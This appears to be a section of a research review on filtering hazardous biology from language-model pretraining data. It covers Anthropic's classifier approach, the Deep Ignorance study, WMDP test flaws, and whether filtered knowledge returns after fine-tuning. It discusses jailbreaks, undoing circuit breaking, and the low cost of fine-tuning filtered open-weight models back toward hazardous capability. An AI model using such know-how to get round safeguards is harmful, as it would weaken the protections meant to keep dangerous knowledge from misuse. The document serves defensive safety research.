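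### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later explained the company's reasoning in a post on X. Wei acknowledged that filtering is attractive mainly because a model with little knowledge of a dangerous topic can't help much with it, even if someone steals the model's weights or finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its safeguards.

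Wei said Anthropic had found that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had "relatively small effects" on what models could do in those subjects. Chen and colleagues' 2.9 points would fit that description, but Wei did not say which experiments the remark referred to and gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how small the effects were or on which tests.

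Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The models would then have been much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk was worth that loss. Chen and colleagues found no significant harm to other abilities, but this is compatible with Anthropic's concern because their filter was narrow and their models were weak.

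Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" as well, presumably training examples of such research, but that did not provide enough assurance. Unlike the other two objections, this one would apply even to a perfect filter, since the model could look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a filtered model can use information it is given.

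Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers because Anthropic can adapt them to different threats and update them when new jailbreaks appear. Anthropic reports that it can create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deployment may take days. Changing a pretraining filter requires retraining the model. Anthropic can also exempt vetted scientists from a classifier, whereas a filtered model lacks the knowledge for every user.

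Classifiers can also hinder legitimate science by flagging harmless questions. When Anthropic retrained one to resist known jailbreaks, its false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Wei's case for classifiers is specific to chemistry and biology. Wei said the balance could be quite different for other threats, such as a model learning from research papers how its developers try to control it, because deleting those papers would remove little useful science.

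### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, had welcomed Anthropic's experiment when it came out. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he described its results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. They were similar in direction, but the effect in *Deep Ignorance* was larger. O'Brien's team had brought WMDP scores close to chance without a notable drop on MMLU's biology questions.

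In a public reply to Wei in 2026, O'Brien called such accounts from leading companies useful but wanted more evidence before anyone became more or less confident in filtering. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-like tests such as WMDP or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether the filter was a simple blocklist or a careful process with several stages. O'Brien also asked whether the company had run the experiments Wei described or extrapolated from simpler ones.

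Chen and colleagues answer most of these questions for the 2025 experiment. They used textbook-like tests and a trained classifier, and they did train the models. The argument about lost science depends on the broader filtering that Wei described, and Anthropic has not published enough to answer any of these questions about it.

O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had used to replace the deleted documents. *Deep Ignorance* replaced its own deleted documents with extra general biology text, which prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues drew their replacements from a larger pool and do not mention favouring biology. If Anthropic chose replacements the same way for its broader filters, better ones might have prevented some of the damage to scientific knowledge.

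The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of model in mind. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it can put classifiers between the model and its users. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without classifiers and remove its refusal training. O'Brien argued that developers of such open-weight models still need methods like filtering, regardless of what works for Claude.

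O'Brien suggested that a developer could pretrain one model on filtered data, release it to the public, and continue training a copy on the removed material so that registered biologists could still use that knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a later post on research with the company AE Studio, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because two versions of a model would require two separate training runs. O'Brien's plan would avoid most of the repeated training, since both versions would share the long first stage.

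The same researchers also tried another method, GRAM, which adds removable groups of neurons to a model and lets only the matching group learn from text on a subject such as virology. Deleting that group afterwards removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as filtering did, at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

These results partly address O'Brien's call for a study of how filtering's effect changes with model size. The gap between models with and without the removable group widened as the models grew. GRAM matched filtering at every size, so filtering's effect presumably grew too, which is a reason to doubt that Chen and colleagues' small drop would stay small in a larger model. However, Anthropic measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they answered questions or performed tasks, and the largest model tested was far smaller than a leading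 commercial model.

The researchers also ran the kind of test that Chen and colleagues had left for later, fine-tuning the models on a small amount of malicious data. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method was easily undone. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. It also accepts that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering could remove them cleanly.

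## Deep Ignorance: removing guessable questions from the test

Anthropic's baseline scored so close to chance that filtering could lower the score only slightly. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem in *Deep Ignorance* (released in August 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference), but they faced another, because a model can answer many of WMDP's biology questions without reading them. They removed the most guessable questions and also built a version of the test that hides the answer options. On the reduced multiple-choice test, the filtered models kept about half of the baseline's margin over chance. With the options hidden, they kept almost none of it. The two results give different estimates of how much the models still know, and the published figures don't settle which one to trust.

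### One baseline and two filters

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained each 6.9-billion-weight model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a short final stage of pretraining on better and more specialised text, about 30% of it academic or encyclopaedic. The team put extra science into this stage to raise the baseline's WMDP score.

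Both filters start from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter deletes any document that contains at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the annealing stage. The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in the annealing stage it keeps flagged documents that a small trained classifier rates as harmless, which lowers the share removed to 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so the weakly filtered model still got plenty of biology. The two filters differ less than their names suggest, since the filtering was identical for ten elevenths of the training.

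Both filters also deleted a lot of harmless text. A random sample of what the weak filter removed includes a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to missing relevant documents, and the filtered models lost little performance elsewhere. On MMLU, the baseline scored 44.9%, the strong-filter model 43.2% and the weak-filter model 44.8%.

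### Answers without questions

The simplest way to guess on the biology test is to always choose the longest option, which scores 46%. The right answer tends to be longer, probably because question writers need detail and qualifications to make it strictly true and can be less careful with the wrong ones.

Language models do even better. O'Brien and colleagues measured the choice-only accuracy of three open models, which is their score when given the answer options but not the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 did slightly better without the questions than the unfiltered baseline did with them (52.79%). It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public.

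Deep Ignorance removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, nearly a third of the total, and kept the other 868. If the models' correct answers had been independent of each other, all three would have been right on only about 14% of the questions, or 179. The much larger overlap means the models were responding to the same features of the answer options.

Those features need not be superficial. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with four answer options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can for a good reason. *BenchMarker* treats only the shortcut as a serious flaw, and checks for it by having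 models guess the missing question.

Knowledge of biology also seems to have helped on the 405 dropped questions. The baseline got 73.33% of them right, the weak-filter model 56.79% and the strong-filter model 49.14%. A cue such as length should help all three models about equally, so it cannot explain a drop of 17 to 24 points. Many of the options are complete statements about biology, and a model that knows the subject can probably tell which one is true without the question. Dropping these questions removed a source of lucky guesses, but it also removed the part of the test on which filtering had made the largest difference.

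WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have a similar weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined which questions an unlearned model got right again after an attack meant to restore the knowledge. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). This suggests a pattern, but with so few questions, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. If the pattern is real, the model may have regained some of its accuracy by guessing better, without recovering the knowledge.

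### Half of the margin remains

The table gives the published scores, with the chance-corrected score of each filtered model calculated from them.

| Questions | Unfiltered baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter | Share of margin kept, strong | Share of margin kept, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% | 54% | 58% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% | 50% | 66% |
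| The remaining 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% | 53% | 49% |
| Cloze version (1,076) | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% | none | 16% |

(The strong filter's multiple-choice scores don't quite add up. Its results on the two groups imply 39.3% overall, about eight questions fewer than the published 39.91%. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

On the 868 remaining questions, the baseline scores 18.2 points above chance, the strong-filter model 9.7 and the weak-filter model 8.9. Filtering therefore removed about half of the baseline's margin above chance. Dropping the guessable questions lowered every model's score, but it barely changed the share of that margin that the strong-filter model kept, because the baseline fell as well. A reader who looks only at the filtered models would see scores fall from around 40% to around 34% and might take this as stronger evidence of ignorance than it is.

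Random guessing on 868 questions scores between 22.1% and 27.9% in 95% of attempts, so the filtered models are clearly not guessing blindly. The common summary of these results as "near chance" fits the cloze scores but not the multiple-choice scores.

The drop appeared in all four filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues compared, one for each combination of the one-step and two-step filters in the two training stages. These models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the 868 questions, while the baseline scored about 43%. Filtering had a smaller effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, the strong-filter model kept 91% of the baseline's margin over chance, and the weak-filter model kept more than 99%.

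The half that remains has three plausible explanations. The filters may have missed some relevant documents. The models may be working out answers from the general biology that the filters left in place, in which case they could beat chance with none of the hazardous material. Or the 868 questions may still be partly guessable.

### What the remaining questions still give away

O'Brien and colleagues dropped a question only if all three screening models got it right without seeing it, so a question that two of them could guess stayed in the test. They do not give the three models' choice-only accuracy on the reduced set, but it follows from the figures they did publish. Llama 3.3 answered 54.67% of the 1,273 questions correctly, which is 696. All 405 dropped questions are among these, which leaves 291 correct answers among the 868 questions that stayed:

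$$\frac{0.5467 \times 1273 - 405}{868} = \frac{291}{868} \approx 33.5\%.$$

The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout (249 questions) and 26.8% for OLMo 2 (233 questions). OLMo's figure is within the range expected from random guessing, Scout's is just outside it, and Llama 3.3's is far outside.

The weak-filter model answered 294 of the 868 questions correctly, and Llama 3.3 answered 291 correctly without seeing the questions. A model can therefore score about 34% on this test without access to the questions, so the filtered models' scores may reflect little knowledge of the subject.

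How little the filtered models know depends on how much the answer options alone help a model of this kind. The next table repeats the chance correction, replacing 25% with each screening model's result. It is again calculated from the published figures and assumes the options help the baseline and filtered models equally.

| Assumed score from the options alone | Share of margin kept, strong filter | Share of margin kept, weak filter |
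|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 53% | 49% |
| 26.8% (as OLMo 2 32B) | 48% | 43% |
| 28.7% (as Llama 4 Scout) | 41% | 36% |
| 33.5% (as Llama 3.3 70B) | 12% | 4% |

Filtering removed nearly all the knowledge that the test can detect if the bottom row is correct, but only half if the top row is. The rows differ by 8.5 points in guessability, which nobody has measured for the filtered models.

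The bottom row is open to doubt because Llama 3.3 has ten times as many weights as the filtered models and trained on far more text, and stronger models seem to get more out of answer options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides the best evidence, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped every question it answered correctly at least five times. About 68% of the questions survived, almost the same share as in *Deep Ignorance*. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below the 25% expected from chance, so the test was clean as measured with Haiku. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same questions, also seeing only the options.

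GPT-5.6 was unusual, however. Ovcharov tested eighteen models that had not been used for screening and subtracted from each model's score what it gained by favouring certain answer positions. Four still beat chance by eight points or more, and the other fourteen by at most about three. If the filtered models behave like those fourteen, the answer options explain little of their nine or ten points above chance, and the upper rows of the table are more accurate.

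The comparison favours the lower rows in three ways. Choosing the longest option, a crude cue that works on WMDP, scores only 27.8% on the Ukrainian exam. Ovcharov's screening rule was also stricter, because one model's successes were enough to remove a question. Finally, the figures of 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% probably understate how guessable the 868 questions are, because they come from the same three models whose correct guesses determined which questions were removed. The test would still contain some questions that a fourth model of similar strength would guess correctly. Ovcharov found that this effect was most extreme for Haiku, which scored below chance.

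Giving the filtered models the 868 sets of options without the questions would resolve most of this. If they scored near 34%, their results on the full questions would be no evidence of knowledge. A score near 25% would mean that the options alone don't help them, and that their margin comes from either general biology or documents the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues report choice-only accuracy for the screening models but not for their own. Other researchers could easily run the check, because the models have been released along with a copy of the test that marks the guessable questions.

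The reduced set of 868 questions will not stay reliable for long. The screening models date from 2024 and 2025, and a much stronger filtered model will probably guess some answers from cues that the screening models missed.

### Hiding the options

The cloze version avoids many of these problems because the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them, pick the odd one out or choose the longest. The tester presents the question followed by one possible answer, records the probability that the model assigns to that answer, and repeats this for the other three. The answer with the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as the model's choice. Deep Ignorance excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

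Here the strong-filter model scored 24.44% and the weak-filter model 26.77%. Both are within the range expected from random guessing, which for this number of questions is 22.4% to 27.6%. This is the best evidence in the study that the filters removed what the benchmark covers.

Filtering lowered scores by a similar amount in both formats, 9 points on the 868 multiple-choice questions and 10 to 12 on the cloze test. Every model scores 7 to 10 points higher when given the options. One would expect this pattern if the options supply a roughly fixed bonus largely unrelated to hazardous biology, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two tests use different sets of questions. For example, the cloze test was not cleared of guessable questions and must still contain at least 208 of the 405 guessable questions.

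The cloze test has its own weakness. A model may know a fact but give a low probability to the question writer's wording, so the test can miss that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested several popular open models, and their results suggest that this happens. Google's small model Gemma 3 4B scored nine points higher than the unfiltered baseline on the 868 multiple-choice questions (52.42% against 43.20%) but no higher on the cloze test (36.15% against 36.34%). Either Gemma is much better at exploiting the answer options, or the cloze test misses a real difference in knowledge.

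Low sensitivity matters most near the bottom of the scale. The baseline scores only 11 points above chance on the cloze test, so a filtered model could retain a fair amount of partial knowledge and still score no differently from one that guesses. The cloze test may well understate what the filtered models know, and the multiple-choice test probably overstates it.

### Practice with the format

Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions explains very little of the difference between the baseline and the filtered models. When the team gave the baseline and the weak-filter model extra practice, both gained about two points on the 868 questions.

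The gap between the models therefore hardly changed, from 9.7 to 9.8 points. O'Brien and colleagues think both models already had enough practice, because the annealing stage included 28.6 million documents from Flan, a large collection of instructions and questions with answers.

Deep Ignorance concludes that the filtered model most likely scores lower because it lacks the knowledge being tested. The check supports that explanation of the gap between the two models. It doesn't show where the filtered model's nine points above chance come from, because a model that is fully used to the format can still get some of its points from cues in the answer options.

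### False documents that raised the score

In another experiment, the team tried to make filtered models' ignorance last longer by teaching them false information. This failed, but the results are informative about the test. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced much of the content with garbled school-level cell biology. The team then took models built with the strong filter and trained them on the rewritten papers.

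Training on the false documents did not work better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, since false statements about biology should not teach a model true ones. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit cues in the questions.

If this is right, a WMDP score can rise without the model learning any of the facts the benchmark is supposed to test. Some of the gap between an unfiltered baseline and a filtered model could then reflect familiarity with biological language. Alternatively, the models may have picked up some true information about which topics belong together, because the rewritten papers were not entirely false. Claude had instructions to leave common knowledge alone in the subtle version and to keep the main subject of each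 paragraph in the garbled one.

The team saw something similar when it altered the models' internal activations to try to bring out correct answers. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. Recovered facts should have raised both scores, so O'Brien and colleagues again suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

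### A filter and a test from the same papers

All of these scores measure knowledge of what WMDP covers, and the team built its filters from WMDP's materials. The benchmark comes with a collection of 24,453 biology papers for unlearning, which includes the papers that the question writers used. The team had a language model extract technical terms from papers in this collection and kept those much more common there than in general biology papers. The team trained the weak filter's classifier on the same collection, on versions of its papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, and on a sample of web pages.

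The filters are therefore especially good at finding the material the test questions draw on, so they may have removed less of the wider subject than the scores suggest.

The published accuracy of the keyword list has the same limitation. O'Brien and colleagues report that the list flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but most of those documents were papers from the WMDP collection or rewritten versions of them. The figures imply that the list also flagged all of the roughly 1,000 relevant web pages in the set, as expected, because the team had sampled those pages from ones the list had already flagged. It is unknown how many relevant web pages contain fewer than two of the listed terms and so stayed in the training data.

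Deep Ignorance acknowledges that it did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data, which would have required labelling a huge number of documents. It infers from the low WMDP scores that the filters must have caught enough of the relevant documents. That is reasonable for the topics in WMDP, but if the benchmark leaves out a topic, a filter could miss every document on it without affecting the score.

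A fine-tuning comparison in the conference version of the paper supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on WMDP's papers and, separately, on an equal amount of text from the removed documents that the classifier had rated most hazardous. WMDP's papers raised scores more, especially on the cloze test. The team takes this as a sign that fine-tuning on WMDP's papers is a demanding test of a filter's durability. The result also suggests that the benchmark is closely tied to its own source papers, since the removed text covered the same broad subject but raised scores less.

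The main weakness of this objection is that the filters are so broad. The list contains terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and it removed about one document in twelve. The filters deleted even basketball reports because they mentioned the pandemic, so they probably also deleted most technical writing about infectious disease, whether or not WMDP covers it. They are more likely to have missed hazardous topics with their own vocabulary and practical knowledge written in plain language.

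A test from another source would help establish how far the removal extends. MMLU, released in 2020, four years before WMDP, has its own questions on virology and medical genetics. The team excluded both subjects from its measures of general knowledge because they overlap with what the filter was meant to remove, but the same overlap would make them useful as a second measure of removal. For its experiments with answers supplied in the prompt, the team generated 1,000 new biology questions from abstracts in the WMDP collection, so these questions share the benchmark's gaps in coverage.

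In their announcement, O'Brien and colleagues describe their aim as preventing biorisk knowledge "as measured by the WMDP-Bio benchmark", and they say in the paper that they did not try to define dangerous biology themselves. Using WMDP is sensible for comparing filtering with unlearning, because most unlearning methods also target it. It is a weaker basis for claiming that a model lacks hazardous biological knowledge in general.

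## Deep Ignorance: fine-tuning and answers supplied in the prompt

The scores in *Deep Ignorance* do not establish how much the filtered models still know, but O'Brien and colleagues ran two other tests. They fine-tuned the models to see whether hidden knowledge would return, and they put the answers in the prompt to see whether the models could use facts they had never learned. Fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered no knowledge, which is good evidence that the knowledge was absent. Fine-tuning on biology papers raised the filtered models' scores, but not to the baseline's level. When the prompt contained the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the baseline.

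### Two models with the same score

Asking a model questions isn't enough to tell whether its knowledge is absent or suppressed, and Deep Ignorance includes an example. Besides filtering, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered baseline. This fine-tuning method scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. The resulting model had been trained on everything the baseline had. The team also made a reinforced version by provoking the unwanted answers during training and training the model not to give them.

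EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the baseline, lists how these models scored before any further training. (Its multiple-choice scores differ slightly from those in the paper's analysis of guessable questions.)

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Baseline with circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
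| Baseline with reinforced circuit breaking | 27.42% | 24.44% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |

The strong-filter model and the model with reinforced circuit breaking have the same score on the cloze test, roughly chance. On the multiple-choice test, the circuit-broken model scores eight points lower than the strong-filter model. Someone who saw only these scores would probably mistake the circuit-broken model for the one that never learned the material.

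### Training on unrelated text

Benign fine-tuning, which is further training on text unrelated to the subject, helps distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. That text can't teach the missing facts, so if a model's score recovers, the facts were probably still in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on general encyclopaedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

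Although an encyclopaedia contains some biology, the circuit-broken models can't have learned the answers there, because the filtered models were fine-tuned on the same articles and did not improve. Benign fine-tuning is therefore the cleanest evidence in the study that the filtered and circuit-broken models differ in the knowledge they contain, and not only in the answers they give.

However, a failure to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than a recovery, because text that revives one kind of suppressed knowledge may not revive another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes an experiment in which a model unlearned material about ten fictional authors, including their names. The form of the sentences used in further training mattered more than their topic. Questions that asked for other authors' names in the original wording did more to bring the names back than questions about the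 same ten authors' birthplaces or jobs.

Encyclopaedia articles don't look much like exam questions, so on this account they could fail to release some suppressed knowledge. The team's check on format practice happens to cover part of that gap, because its harmless multiple-choice questions have the same format as the test. If the filtered model had held suppressed knowledge that such questions could release, it should have gained more from them than the baseline did.

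### Training on the subject itself

Fine-tuning on the forget domain, the subject that the filter was meant to remove, is harder to interpret because it can both restore knowledge a model already had and add new knowledge. A higher score afterwards is therefore no evidence that the knowledge was there before. Only the amount of training needed to raise the score is informative, and only in comparison with other models. If one model reaches the same score as another with much less training, it probably had more of the knowledge to begin with.

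*Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on the WMDP collection of biology papers. The test questions were based on these papers, so even a completely ignorant model should improve after training on them, and all the models did, including the baseline. The circuit-broken models returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of training. The filtered models were still below it after 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens. The claim that filtering beats earlier methods by more than an order of magnitude comes from this contrast. In the ten earlier studies the paper lists for comparison, the longest fine-tuning runs lasted between 8 and 3,000 steps.

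It is less clear how much of the gap remained at the end of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores as curves and describe the difference in words, calling the filtered models "noticeably worse" than the baseline, and O'Brien wrote at the time that they were "well below" it. Before fine-tuning, the gap was 8 to 9 points on the multiple-choice test and 10 to 12 on the cloze test, so these phrases probably describe a difference of several points.

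The comparison is also ambiguous because the team fine-tuned the baseline too. After fine-tuning, a filtered model can score lower than the fine-tuned baseline but higher than the baseline did before fine-tuning. The extra training would then have made up for everything the filter removed, at least as measured by the test. The filter would still have had some effect, since someone who wanted this knowledge would do better to start from the unfiltered model.

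The team counts a model as tamper-resistant if it scores below the baseline after fine-tuning. This standard is lenient, because a filtered model could regain nine tenths of the gap and still meet it. The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, which is less than a thousandth of pretraining in tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say in their announcement that they focus on resistance rather than robustness, and do not expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

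A co-author of the study claimed more strongly in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but the filtered models' scores on the biology test rose during further training. A reader of the announcement would probably conclude that ignorance acquired in pretraining is permanent, which the experiment does not show and the paper does not say.

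O'Brien and colleagues warn that tests of this kind "can only offer a lower bound for the worst possible case behavior". A determined person could reach at least the team's highest score, and they think other methods would probably draw out more. However, a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model has recovered facts. Some of their other tests raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores, perhaps by teaching the models test-taking tricks.

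### When slow learning is not ignorance

All of this assumes that a model which still has the knowledge will relearn it faster. That is usually a sensible assumption, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample.

Imagine a model that consists of a single number, $\theta$, which starts at zero. Its training data contains one unwanted example, whose answer is either $+1$ or $-1$, and many harmless examples, whose answer is always 0. Each training step moves $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the current answer. The unwanted example therefore moves $\theta$ to $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, and every harmless example after that shrinks it. After $n$ of them,

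$$\theta = \pm\,\eta\,(1-\eta)^n.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 50, $\theta$ is about $\pm 0.0005$. Its sign still gives the unwanted answer exactly, so the model has lost no information. But retraining on the unwanted example would start with $\theta$ at practically zero and take about as long as training a model that never saw the example, so a relearning test would not detect the knowledge the model still has.

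Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Two sets of weights can give the same answers and still respond differently to training, so the team converted the models into forms that give the same answers and compared how fast they learned. The table gives average accuracy at the end of three fine-tuning runs, which were far shorter than O'Brien's.

| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Questions held back |
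|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, converted | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered baseline, converted | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In their original forms, the filtered model is well behind the baseline. Converting the baseline made it finish below the filtered model on the held-out questions, even though it had lost no knowledge. Converting the filtered model let it catch up with the original baseline on the questions used in fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues call the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of how the weights happen to be expressed, and suggest that filtering may offer little or no resistance.

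The results don't fully support the second half of that claim. A model can memorise the questions it trains on, so the held-back questions are a better measure of knowledge, and on those the converted filtered model still scored six points below the original baseline. With three runs per model and a fair amount of variation between runs, that difference might be real or might be chance. The comparison also favours the filtered model, which was converted to a faster form while the baseline was left in its original one. Still, the converted baseline clearly shows that a model can look ignorant in a relearning test when it isn't. Relearning speed depends on something besides knowledge, so a developer who reports only speed can't say how much of it is due to what the filter removed.

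Glarou and Jaggi's experiment supports the same conclusion. They filtered medical documents out of the training data for models with about a billion weights. The filtered model needed about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. They trained another model on the same filtered data, but at intervals during pretraining they also used some of the removed documents to train it to predict medical text badly. This model needed about 2.1 million tokens, roughly twenty times as many. The model exposed to medical documents was therefore more resistant, but it would have been less resistant if resistance measured absence.

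Their filtered model also lost its resistance after reading about one three-thousandth as much text as O'Brien's filtered models had read while still behind. Model size and subject must explain some of the difference, but the measure probably matters more. Loss on medical papers falls as soon as a model learns the field's vocabulary and style, whereas a higher score on exam questions usually requires facts. "Resistant to 300 million tokens" therefore describes the result of one test, and another test of the same model could give a very different number.

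### Answers supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what a filtered model can do with information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP collection. An expert was meant to be able to answer each question unaided, while a non-expert was meant to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They also told Claude to try not to make the right answer the longest, because picking the longest answer works so well on WMDP.

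Each model answered the questions twice, once without the abstract in the prompt ("closed-book") and once with it ("open-book"). O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and slightly below the baseline with it. The remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the abstract and what a model learned in training.

This is usually told as bad news for filtering, and for safety it is. As evidence of absent knowledge it is rather good news. The open-book result shows that the filtered model could cope with the format and was willing to answer. A model that refused questions on this subject, or was thrown by their vocabulary, should have done badly both times. The filtered model failed only when the facts were missing from the prompt, which is what one would expect if they were missing from its weights as well. (Some of the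 open-book success may be simple matching of words between the abstract and the options, so it is not proof that the model understood the biology.)

Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject itself, so it matters little whether a fact comes from the weights or the prompt.

Knowledge is only one part of capability. The filter removed facts about a subject but left the model able to read, compare and draw conclusions. A claim that the model lacks hazardous knowledge therefore applies only to the model on its own, and it offers little reassurance once the model has a search tool or a user who supplies papers. Jerry Wei of Anthropic made the same objection to filtering, and this experiment supports it.

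The result may give only limited support to this conclusion, because the test was easy. The team designed the questions to be trivial to answer with the passage and always supplied the right passage. A person working on a real project would have to find the relevant papers, notice where they disagree and work out why something had failed. Background knowledge probably helps more with those tasks than with finding an answer in an abstract, so the filtered model might fall further behind the baseline on them, but *Deep Ignorance* did not test this.

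Adding circuit breaking does not solve the problem for models with public weights, because fine-tuning undoes it. No combination of protections that O'Brien and colleagues tried held up when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages. They also found that filtered models can use documents that were not in their training data. A company that keeps its weights private could therefore filter its model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library for users it trusts.

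### How much resistance is enough

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing, similar to what they spent restoring their own largest filtered protein models.

The estimate is based on O'Brien's report that the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs, which puts the cost of one run at about $50. If each run took 17 hours, one run would cost about $170, but a safety case should not depend on this difference.

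A more serious problem is that Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough training to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were still below the baseline at that point, so the cost of a full recovery is unknown and probably higher than the estimate.

It may not be much higher, though. O'Brien and colleagues think the bottleneck is good data rather than computing. They write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They note that WMDP cost $200,000 or more and suggest that a high-quality collection for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars. A collection of hazardous material might be much harder to put together, because it would take people with the right expertise.

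Maiwald and colleagues accept part of this. Their estimate assumes that suitable data is readily available, and they add that some people would lack the skill to fine-tune a model. So the two groups agree that the computing is cheap. They disagree mostly about whether to count the cost of the data, which nobody has measured.

The $200,000 is a poor guide because it paid for specialists to write thousands of questions in three subjects, whereas the biology collection consists of papers already published by others. But the team doing the fine-tuning had an unusual advantage. Its collection included the test's own source papers, so it knew which text would raise the score. Someone seeking real hazardous knowledge would have no equivalent list of sources and might not be able to tell good material from bad. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into such a collection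 and its effect on a model is not well understood.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the search tool directly. By autumn 2026, O'Brien no longer thought that having the facts was a reason to expect little help from a capable model. AI agents were by then running O'Brien's own experiments around the clock, and they were a great help even to someone who already knew how to code.

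O'Brien now calls filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" because people can fine-tune a model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. O'Brien also worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture", and wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that would stop a model from learning the dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it.

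## Medicine and other harmless domains as substitutes for hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues could measure a drop in WMDP scores only because their models were fairly large and were trained on extra science text. Smaller models learn so little about weapons-related biology that a filter has almost nothing to remove. Researchers with smaller budgets therefore filter out a large, harmless subject, usually medicine, that even a small model learns something about.

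Filtering works well in these experiments, and the gap in loss between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. But the numbers are easy to misread. One study estimates a 7,000-fold effect, yet a similar model made up the difference after very little fine-tuning. Estimates of how much text it takes to undo a filter range from about 100,000 to 92 million tokens. Medicine is also a far broader subject than the knowledge developers want to remove.

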